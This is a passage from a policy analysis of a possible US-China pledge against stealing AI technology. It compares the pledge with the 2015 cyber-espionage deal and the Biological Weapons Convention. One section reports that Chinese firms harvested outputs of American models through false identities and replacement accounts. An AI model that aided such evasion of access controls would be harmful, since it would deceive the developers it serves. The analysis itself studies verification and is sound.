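Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. In Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

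There is a good argument that distillation is only a breach of contract. The customer pays for the answers, and the developer still has its model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but breaking a private company's terms of use is not in itself a crime. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. American developers are also in an awkward position to accuse others, since they trained their models on a great deal of writing without asking the writers.

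O'Brien gives another example of borrowing in the opposite direction. The American company Anysphere based a version of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, so Anysphere did not need false accounts to get it.

The argument for calling it theft rests on deception. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these customers had to hide who they were. Someone who joins a factory tour under a false name to photograph the machines has done more than break the rules of the tour. American trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but permits reverse engineering, and these campaigns seem to involve both. It is also hard to call an answer secret when the company sells it to millions of people, though the reasoning that a developer deliberately hides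 is more plausibly a secret.

The drafters of a pledge could avoid the word "theft" and describe the prohibited conduct, such as using false identities to collect a model's output for training a competitor. The pledge would then not restrict ordinary distillation.

### Two thousand pages from Google

Employees can also take AI knowledge in pieces. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to Information Age. That averages about six pages a day. The material covered the chips, other hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Ding began copying while an early-stage Chinese technology company was recruiting him.

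The March 2024 indictment describes how Google found out. Ding had pasted text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google from noticing immediately. In early December 2023, Google detected another upload. Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. After he resigned later that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old.

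Google had the relevant records the whole time, but it examined them closely only after learning what Ding was doing in China. The delay was nearly five times Mandiant's median for espionage, and Ding was a single employee without the tools of a state hacking agency.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft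 Trial*).

In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). This was more than four years after the first upload, and Ding's appeal was under way.

Evidence of AI theft will rarely be better than it was in Ding's case. Prosecutors had the files and the thief, but in an 11-day trial they could not prove the link to a state that a criminal conviction required. A government judging compliance with a pledge could accept weaker proof than a court does. It would also have to decide whether the state was involved, whereas Chhabria ruled on what Ding knew and intended. Chinese officials might have supported the start-up without Ding's knowledge.

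### How much did distillation narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing does not fit the American view very well. SCSP's study compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the distillation they describe, and the gap widened during its first year.

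Distillation may still have helped. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened further in 2025 if they had stopped. The agencies say that distillation helped produce R1 itself, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SCSP puts K3 and Fable 5 only five points apart, but a company with strong engineers could both distil a model and come close to matching it by other means. SCSP accepts that test scores cannot separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

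The scores may also make the Chinese models look closer than they are. Kratsios argued in the memorandum that distillers can release products that appear comparable on selected tests. If so, the distillers have closed less of the gap than the charts suggest. It is hard to argue both that distilled models only look good on tests and that distillation has closed most of a real gap.

Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' rapid advances "in significant part" to American models. It has more data than outsiders, but it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, which it says distillation at scale also requires. It could test the claim by taking an older Chinese model with published weights, training one copy with the questions and answers in its logs and another without them, and comparing the two. The result would not show how many months the real companies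 saved, but it would be much better evidence than a chart of the gap between American and Chinese models.

Unlike stolen training methods, distillation also tends to keep companies that rely on it behind the developer of the teacher model, because the student learns from a model that already exists. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the leaders' breakthroughs.

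Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies, but nobody has shown by how much, and whether the campaigns were significant depends on the amount. Suppose China is eight months behind today. If it would have been 16 months behind without distillation, the campaigns cut the American lead in half, which would make them a significant theft under the threshold proposed earlier. If it would have been ten months behind, they cut the lead by a fifth. No published evidence rules out either figure.

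### Which acts a pledge would have to name

The table compares three promises. The first covers only governments' own acts, the second also forbids knowing support, and the third obliges each government to act once the other has sent it evidence.

| Act | Government's own acts only | Also forbids knowing support | Also requires action after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency distils a model through false accounts | Breach | Breach | Breach |
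| A ministry pays a company to do it | Arguable | Breach | Breach |
| A company does it alone, and officials know | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach if the government ignores the notice |
| An engineer takes documents to a private start-up | No breach | No breach without state backing | Breach if the government ignores the notice |
| A government promotes distillation in general | No breach | No breach | No breach |

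The last row describes what Reuters found in Chinese government documents, which encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The third row fits the September advisory's claim that Beijing was likely aware.

A duty to act after notice would make it easier to prove that a government knew. Washington could send Beijing the names of a company and the transfer stations it used, and Beijing would have an agreed period to stop them. Chinese officials' reply in Chengdu suggests that they might at least discuss such a duty. The American developer could verify part of the result without inspectors in China by checking its own logs to see whether the traffic had stopped.

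But the traffic might stop only because the distiller had moved to new accounts. Anthropic reports that when it bans one account, another takes its place. The notice would also have to contain enough evidence to persuade Beijing, and distillers would learn from the same evidence how Anthropic had recognised them. Beijing would presumably want the duty to apply to Washington too, which would then have to investigate American companies on evidence supplied by China.

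## The US-China pledge of 2015, a no-theft promise without verification

On September 25, 2015, during Xi Jinping's visit to Barack Obama in Washington, China and the United States promised not to hack companies for commercial secrets. This is the closest agreement to a no-theft pledge on AI, and the next few years give some idea of what such a promise achieves without an agreed way to verify it.

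### What the presidents promised

The promise is a single sentence in the White House's wide-ranging *Fact Sheet* (2015) on the visit. Under it, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The wording excluded a lot of theft. "Cyber-enabled" limits the promise to hacking, so a spy who recruits an employee does not break it. The words about intent exempt hacking for national security, which would let a government copy the plans of a fighter jet for its own air force. American officials wanted that exemption too. That year, they suspected Chinese hackers of stealing data on 22 million people from the government's personnel office, but they treated the theft as ordinary spying. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence,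 said he "kind of salutes them", as Segal recalls in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*.

"Knowingly support" is vaguer still. An official who pays a contractor to hack a company clearly supports the theft. It is less clear whether buying the secrets afterwards counts as support, or failing to arrest a hacker everyone in the ministry knows about. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but hoped Xi would show that the government was not sponsoring hackers and would act against private ones when it learned of them.

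The two presidents described the promise differently. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limits it to theft "for commercial advantage". Xi rules out "online theft of intellectual properties" in general, which would include the fighter jet. His broader wording was probably not a deliberate concession, because he was speaking through an interpreter and the written text is narrower.

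The fact sheet does not define "theft" or "support", provide for inspections, or name anyone to decide whether a government has broken the pledge. It does set up a complaint process, in which each government would answer the other's requests for information about hacking and ministers would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well those requests were answered. The two governments would also have a hotline for disputes. In practice, the victim's government could ask the suspect's government to investigate. Obama said the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that the United States would be watching.

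### The threat behind the promise

China agreed to the pledge after two and a half years of growing American pressure. In February 2013 Mandiant reported that hackers had broken into 141 companies in 20 industries since 2006. It linked the hackers to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which had a similar mission and resources and worked in the area the attacks seemed to come from. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a memo for the Senate Finance Committee, describes the US government's next steps. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking five American companies and a labour union, the first such case against another state's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers and on those who benefited from their thefts.

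By late summer, newspapers reported that sanctions on Chinese companies were nearly ready. On September 16, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. China sent a senior delegation to Washington that month for four days of talks. Some analysts thought imposing sanctions just before Xi's state visit would have made him cancel it.

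Another set of Chinese promises suggests how much the threat mattered. The US Trade Representative counted at least eight promises China made between 2010 and 2016 not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access, and found that the problem remained unaddressed at the start of 2017. The United States had never brought a World Trade Organization case over it, and companies kept quiet because they feared retaliation. There was no good way to verify either these promises or the hacking promise, but China made the hacking promise when it was facing a specific penalty on a known date.

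### What FireEye counted

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, published *Redline Drawn*, the best-known study of what happened after the pledge. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served the Chinese state. FireEye had found 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. It counted any case in which the hackers got into a network from outside, whether or not they took anything.

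FireEye published the monthly numbers only as a graph. In *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, Segal, director of the cyber policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the number at 60 in February 2013 and under ten in May 2016. Chua (2017) estimated the values between those dates from the graph by eye in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

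| Month | Active break-ins | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant publishes its report on Unit 61398 |
| December 2014 | 35 | Seven months after the indictment of the five officers |
| August 2015 | 15 | Newspapers report that sanctions are in preparation |
| September 2015 | 10 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| May 2016 | 3 | Last month of the study |

On these figures, seven-eighths of the decline had happened by the month of the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and concluded that the pledge was part of a longer change rather than a turning point.

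The graph shows break-ins that were active in each month, not new ones. With a steady fall from 60 to 3 over 40 months, the monthly counts add up to 1,260. That is almost five times the 262 break-ins FireEye found, so the average break-in must have been counted in about five months. The line could therefore have fallen because hackers broke in less often or because victims removed them sooner.

The last months of FireEye's data also look better than they were, because some victims had not yet discovered the break-ins. Even in 2025, espionage victims took a median of about four months to discover an intruder. If half of the remaining undiscovered break-ins are discovered every four months, FireEye would have known by June 2016 of about 98 percent of the break-ins that began in mid-2014, 79 percent of those from September 2015 and only 16 percent of those from May 2016. Late discovery cannot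 explain a decline that began in 2014, but it makes the data for the months after the pledge hard to interpret.

Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. In April and May 2016, three of them broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them. Another group entered an American software company in 2012, returned in 2014 to package files on navigation projects, and came back in early 2016 to look at files on the same projects. FireEye describes ten cases. In two, the hackers had packed up files, apparently ready to send, and in others they stole passwords, but FireEye did not report seeing any technology leave a network after the pledge. The cases show that the hackers were still interested, but they do not prove that China had broken a promise about theft.

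### Four explanations for the decline

FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms of the army, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from the American government. Others gave the pledge more credit or suspected the hackers had become better at hiding.

Better concealment cannot account for most of the decline. If the hackers had been as busy in May 2016 as in February 2013, the share of break-ins that FireEye could see would have had to fall by a factor of 20. If that share had halved, the true number of break-ins would still have fallen by 90 percent, compared with the 95 percent FireEye observed. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, Porter (2017), then FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, accepts that the company may have missed stealthier hackers but thinks theft could not have continued at the old level without some victim or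 security company noticing.

It is more plausible that the hackers became more selective. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official, said of the Chinese hackers, "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." If the hackers gave up 50 careless break-ins but kept the ten that produced the best secrets, American companies would have gained less than the graph suggests.

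The timing of the decline partly fits military reform. Xi took charge of a new group on internet security in February 2014 and was punishing officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which may have included hacking companies for private clients. But he did not put the army's hackers under a single new force until December 31, 2015, after most of the decline had occurred. American pressure fits better, since the decline began soon after the May 2014 indictment. However, unnamed officials told The Washington Post that the indictment had moved much of the hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, so some of the apparent restraint may have been a shift between agencies.

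It is harder to credit the pledge itself with a large effect. Chua argues that it sped up the decline, because the number of active break-ins fell by 57 percent between December 2014 and August 2015 and by 70 percent between September 2015 and May 2016. But the 70 percent drop was only seven break-ins, from ten to three. If the number had kept shrinking at the earlier monthly percentage, it would have been about six in May 2016, which leaves a reduction of three to attribute to the pledge. If it had kept falling by 2.5 a month, it would have reached zero in February, which leaves no reduction to attribute to the pledge.

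Chua also found that the number varied less from month to month after the pledge, and took this as a sign of steadier Chinese behaviour. The smaller variation adds no further evidence, because a number already below ten has little room to vary.

These comparisons may understate the pledge's effect, because the number dropped sharply in the weeks before the summit. FireEye thought China might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit. If Chinese officials were cutting back because they were about to make a promise, the negotiations deserve some credit for the drop, even though it came before the pledge.

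The best evidence that the pledge worked is a change in the hackers' targets. A promise about commercial theft should reduce hacking of purely civilian companies more than hacking of defence companies, whereas better concealment or a general cut in hacking would affect both. Porter reports that after September 2015 FireEye saw a dramatic decrease in attacks on companies doing genetic research, a priority of China's economic plans, while attacks on makers of defence and dual-use technology continued. He had seen no theft of unambiguously civilian technology since the pledge. But he gives no figures for genetic research, the study was internal, and other security companies had reported attacks on drug companies within three weeks of the pledge.

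FireEye could have run a stronger test by publishing separate monthly figures for the United States and the other 25 countries. A larger fall in the United States would have suggested that the pledge had an effect, at least in the months before China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015 and to the G20 group of large economies in November. Some hackers seem to have changed targets. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

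American pressure probably did the most to reduce the number of break-ins, Xi's disciplining of the army helped somewhat, and the pledge then steered the remaining hackers away from civilian targets.

### What one company can see

FireEye had a wide view for a private company. It served 3,100 customers in 67 countries, according to *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weedon, 2015), and Porter says they included more than half of the 500 largest American companies. It was much less likely to see a break-in at a small supplier, start-up or foreign subsidiary that had not hired a security company. A State Department security report, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'*, raised this possibility. Hackers could try to avoid FireEye by choosing victims who were not its customers.

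FireEye also had interests of its own. One of its explanations for the decline credited public exposure, including Mandiant's 2013 report. But a company that sells protection against hackers has little to gain from announcing that there are fewer of them, which makes the decline itself more believable.

A count of break-ins doesn't reflect how much each victim lost. Some hackers were breaking into managed service providers, which run the computer systems of many other companies. One break-in at a provider with 50 clients could expose all 50, so the number of break-ins might fall while the number of companies at risk rose.

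Counting break-ins would be even less useful for AI. FireEye could see a trend because it counted dozens of break-ins a month, but only a few companies have frontier models, and a thief may need to succeed only once. Even if thieves had been stealing one model a year on average and a pledge changed nothing, there would be a 37 percent chance of a year without a theft (e⁻¹, if the thefts are independent). The chance of seeing no thefts would fall to 5 percent only after three years, when the models the pledge was supposed to protect would be long out of date.

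### The findings of violation

The first official finding of a violation came 30 months after the pledge. In August 2017, the Trump administration opened an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that lets the president penalise unfair foreign practices. On March 22, 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting the theft of secrets from American companies' networks. Its report found that this violated the pledge, and China denied any role in the attacks, according to Asia Times.

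Other parts of the American government were less definite. Mitchell (2018) reports in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that in July 2018 the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more talks. In August Michael Moss, the deputy director of the government's centre for intelligence on cyber threats, told senators that Chinese activity continued "at volumes significantly lower" than before the pledge. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike named China the most active state hacker of the first half of 2018.

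These statements can all be true. A country can hack much less than it used to and still hack more than anyone else, and a few serious thefts are enough to break a promise. But the government never published figures on Chinese hacking, so outsiders could not tell whether the pledge was mostly working. The regular talks that might have dealt with the question had also faded, with one round in 2015, two in 2016 and one in October 2017, after which the trade dispute may have ended them.

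In December 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over a hacking campaign that it said had lasted more than a decade and continued into 2018. It alleged that they belonged to a group known as APT10, worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and broke into managed service providers, reaching clients in at least a dozen countries and in industries from banking to mining. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the alleged hacking violated the 2015 pledge. The case was one of three in late 2018 in which prosecutors alleged that a branch of the ministry was behind the crimes. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless and the prosecution a serious violation of international norms, according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over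 Hacking Companies and Agencies*.

Prosecutors may well have been right about who did the hacking, but to show that it broke the pledge, they also needed to show that its purpose was commercial. Rosenstein's public case for that was weaker. He pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries that China had chosen to promote in its Made in China 2025 plan. But several of the plan's ten advanced manufacturing industries would also interest a spy looking for military technology. The same group had also taken the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which the pledge allowed.

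American accusations have continued since then, but the distillation advisory of September 2026 did not allege the knowing support that the 2015 text forbids.

### What the pledge was worth

The United States gave up little to get the promise. Obama held back the sanctions but told reporters that he could still use them against hackers, "either retrospectively or prospectively". Hacking of American companies then fell for at least a few months, and if Moss was right, it was still lower three years later. The pledge was worth getting even if it caused only a small part of this decline.

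The pledge also gave other governments a reason to join in accusing China. China had accepted the distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying, first with the United States and then with Britain, the G20 and others. When the United States charged the APT10 hackers, Britain accused China of breaking its promises to the British government and the G20 (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). Without those promises, Britain could still have condemned the hacking, but it could not have called it a broken promise. China denied everything, so the benefit depended on what the allies were prepared to do next.

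Porter argues that without published evidence of the decline, such as FireEye's figures, one ambiguous break-in might have convinced Washington that China was cheating, even if it was mostly complying. A government that keeps its promise therefore also needs the other side to be able to verify its compliance.

The main harm came later, when the United States was slow to penalise violations and chose a penalty poorly matched to them. Donald Trump ordered tariffs in March 2018 in response to four complaints about Chinese trade practices, only one of which was hacking. China could not have escaped the tariffs by ending the hacking, so the tariffs did little to deter it.

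A weakly verified promise can also make victims careless. Segal wrote a year after the pledge that much of the heat had gone out of the issue and that Russian hacking now dominated the headlines. There is no sign that American companies cut their security as a result, but it would not take much carelessness to cancel the benefit. If a pledge reduces attempted thefts by a fraction r, the victim ends up worse off when each remaining attempt becomes more likely to succeed by a fraction larger than

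r/(1 − r).

If the pledge reduces attempts by 30 percent, it does net harm when the success rate rises by more than 43 percent, for example from 10 percent to 15 percent. The success rate could rise that much without any carelessness by the victim if hackers make fewer but better attempts.

A promise about AI on the same terms would probably be worth having, as long as the United States again gave up almost nothing for it. Loosening chip controls in exchange would be a bad trade, because those controls help even against thefts that nobody notices.

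### Stealing a model for the army

It was already hard to distinguish commercial from security espionage in 2015. FireEye often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could be as useful to an army as to a company. It could not tell which purpose the hackers had without knowing what happened to the data afterwards. But the choice of victim gave analysts some evidence, since a crop-breeding company, for example, has few military secrets.

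The choice of victim is almost no evidence of why a frontier AI model was stolen. The owner is a private company, and the same model can be used to write advertisements or to search a foreign navy's software for flaws. A Chinese official could say that the army needed the model and quote American officials in support, since Washington defends its chip controls largely on the grounds that AI has military uses. The 2018 order for tariffs had the same weakness. In it, the US accused China of stealing secrets for "military modernization" as well as economic development (Federal Register, 2018), but the pledge did not forbid theft for military modernization.

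A government could also steal a model for its intelligence service and give a copy to a favoured company six months later. The 2015 wording depends on the intent behind the theft and does not mention what the government does with the secrets afterwards. A software company with enough chips could run the model the same day it received it, whereas stolen aircraft plans help only a company that can build aircraft.

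The exemption is a poor fit for effective verification in any case, because Nitze's standard is about militarily significant violations. The 2015 wording would allow stealing a model for the Chinese army, which would be militarily significant, but prohibit stealing it to improve a shopping app, which would not.

The drafters could avoid this by banning the copying of model weights for any purpose, which would also make violations easier to prove. If investigators also had to prove a commercial motive and succeeded half the time, they could establish only half as many violations, and the penalty needed to deter a thief who keeps everything it stole would double.

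A ban of this kind would require more of Washington than the 2015 promise did. Obama said then that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so the pledge required no change in American behaviour. American intelligence agencies would presumably like to obtain a model that the Chinese army uses, and a ban would forbid that. The two governments might agree to leave each other's weights alone but keep spying on what the models can do and who uses them. This line would be fairly clear for weights but much less clear for training methods, because a good intelligence report on how a rival trains its models may contain the secrets the pledge is meant to protect.

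## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban that hid a large violation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Like the hacking pledge of 2015, it has no provision for verification, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale for almost two decades.

### Why the convention had no inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had also given up its programme and had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The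 convention came into force in March 1975.

James Leonard, an American ambassador who worked on the convention, recalled in 2001 that the negotiators had thought verification impossible. *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2002) includes his testimony and an explanation of the difficulty by Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official. An army needs many tons of a chemical agent for a militarily significant stock but only pounds of a biological one. The equipment to make the biological agent fits in an ordinary building and is similar to what breweries and vaccine plants use. The convention also allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, so an investigator has to establish what the work is for.

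A government that suspected a violation could raise it with the accused or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept such weak terms because it had already decided to give up these weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be no worse armed than without the treaty, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

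### What the Soviet Union built

At about the time Nixon ended the American programme, the Soviet government decided to start a large new one based on genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the programme. Biopreparat alone employed several thousand scientists and technicians, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, according to *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* in The Irish Times.

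In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the CIA blamed biological weapons research. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, doubted the CIA's account. An American professor who had been living in the city told him that nothing extraordinary had happened there. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, other scientists thought the anthrax could have leaked from defensive research, which the convention permits. Even proof of a leak would therefore not have proved a violation. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

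The West learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. Britain quietly told the United States. When President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta about five weeks after the defection, he did not mention the programme. The National Security Archive points out that the two leaders had other pressing matters to discuss, including the future of Germany. Bush and the British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major later challenged Gorbachev about the programme.

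Russia admitted the programme in 1992, and its new president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered the work to stop. The Spectator (1993) reported signs by January 1993 that officials were disobeying the order. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, reached the United States in late 1992 and gave American officials a second inside account.

The convention failed Nitze's test because Western governments discovered the violation only after the Soviet Union had built its factories and weapons. They also had no agreed way to make the Soviets give them up.

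### The inspection plan of 2001

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add checks to the convention. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. Under it, each country would declare its biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some other facilities every year. Inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random. A government could also request an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak in any member country.

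*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that in July more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported using this text to reach an agreement. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could save it. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that their number and locations kept changing. Governments would declare only some of these, and inspectors would visit only some of the declared ones.

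Suppose a country has 10,000 such facilities, declares 500 of them and receives 25 visits a year. If the secret weapons work were equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, inspectors would have a 0.25 percent chance of visiting the right one each year. But a violator would put the work at an undeclared site, which would reduce the chance to zero. Only an investigation requested by another government could then find it, and that government would first have to know where to look.

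Mahley also thought the protocol would do harm, because inspectors might learn companies' secrets and even declarations could help an enemy. He had told Congress two weeks earlier that if the United States had to name its biodefence laboratories and the germs they studied, an attacker could work out which germs it was preparing for and choose another. A no-theft pledge that made AI companies describe their security to foreign inspectors would have the same defect.

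### Can weak checks be worse than none?

In November 2001 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said the protocol would have given violators a "safe harbor" while "lulling us into a false sense of security". In the same speech, which the Acronym Institute published, he denied that such an agreement was "better than nothing".

Pearson and colleagues replied that violators would probably refuse to join the protocol, because it would make exposure more likely, and that its supporters had never presented it as a complete solution. They also thought Bolton was in a poor position to complain about cheating, because the United States had not used the convention's procedure for consulting other members about suspected violations, which Cuba had used in 1997.

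The first reply includes a large concession, because if violators stayed out, inspectors would spend their time in countries with nothing to hide, as Mahley had complained. A country that refused to join would at least draw attention, but its refusal would be weak evidence of guilt, since the United States had refused too.

Leonard made a better argument for the protocol when he told Congress that a government planning to cheat could never rule out that someone would defect with evidence or that its cleaners would miss a trace. Foreign governments also tended to overestimate what American intelligence could see. Leonard therefore thought even a weak protocol would be a substantial deterrent. Under the protocol, Britain could have used a defector's information to request an investigation of a particular institute. Lacey objected that the violator would have time to clean up before inspectors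 arrived.

The inspections in Iraq after the 1991 war support Leonard up to a point. Inspectors found far more material for growing bacteria than Iraq needed. Iraqi officials said that somebody had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order. But Iraq had lost the war and had to accept much more intrusive inspections than the protocol provided for.

Bolton's "false sense of security" depends on how people interpret a clean inspection. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a secret programme, and that an inspection would expose such a programme 5 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the country is cheating becomes

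(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70),

or about 29 percent. The inspection has told the analysts almost nothing, and it does harm only if their government reacts as though it had told them much more. That is a real danger, since politicians who have negotiated a treaty like to announce that it is working. But a government could avoid it by publishing its estimate of what the inspections would miss.

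The same calculation applies to AI companies. If a company would notice half of all thefts and has noticed none, the estimated chance that someone has stolen its model should fall from, say, 30 percent to about 18 percent. An annual statement that neither country had found a theft would be true, but there would still be a substantial chance that one had occurred.

### The verification talks in 2026

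The United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate in December 2001, but no other country supported this, according to the Arms Control Association. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the convention's members set up a new working group. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the new group failed to finish its report in December 2025.

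By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 percent of the text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had settled almost all of a list of possible topics for future verification discussions. More than 50 years after the convention came into force, its members were still deciding which aspects of verification to discuss. They also disagreed about export controls on biological materials and technology, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The United Nations has scheduled the group's final session for December 7 to 11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" if the members cannot agree.

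### When an unverified ban is worth signing

The Soviet violation does not show that the United States was wrong to sign. Suppose a government expects to suffer harm H from other countries' violations if there is no ban, and a ban would reduce that harm by a fraction r. The government loses C by giving up the activity itself and D by trusting the promise too much. Signing is worthwhile if

rH > C + D.

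For the United States in 1972, C was almost zero because Nixon had already given up the weapons. The ban apparently did not restrain the Soviet Union, but it may have restrained other countries. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many people had feared. But many governments may never have wanted them, so nobody can say how much the convention contributed. A pledge between only the United States and China would not have this benefit, because its value would depend entirely on how those two countries behaved.

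Suppose the United States expects Chinese theft to shorten its AI lead by six months over the life of a pledge, and the pledge would prevent a tenth of that loss, or about 18 days. If the United States would lose three days of its lead by giving up its own theft and ten through carelessness, the pledge is worth signing. It would no longer be worth signing if Beijing also wanted looser chip controls that would shorten the lead by another month.

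In the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, both superpowers promised to give up the same kind of weapon. Under a pledge not to steal AI technology, the two sides would give up much less equal amounts. Anyone can download many of China's best models, so the United States would give up little except the chance to steal military ones. China would give up the chance to gain perhaps eight months from one theft, so it would have a strong reason to demand something in return, or to sign and cheat. If China took the lead, these incentives would reverse, and the United States might find its own promise harder to keep.

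Another weakness of the biological ban was that a secret Soviet arsenal was potentially more useful once the Americans had destroyed theirs and could no longer respond in kind. Under a pledge not to steal AI technology, American restraint would not make Chinese cheating more attractive, because stolen weights would be worth about the same to China whether or not American spies were stealing Chinese models.

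**What a hidden violation would gain.** The Soviet programme could have killed huge numbers of people but did not give Moscow a decisive advantage. Using the weapons against the United States would have risked nuclear war, and a secret arsenal could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed. A stolen AI model, by contrast, is useful while secret, and using it to find software flaws would not provoke anything like a nuclear response. A no-theft pledge therefore fails this test, at least for the most capable models. The pledge does better for an ordinary commercial model that the thief's own companies will soon match.

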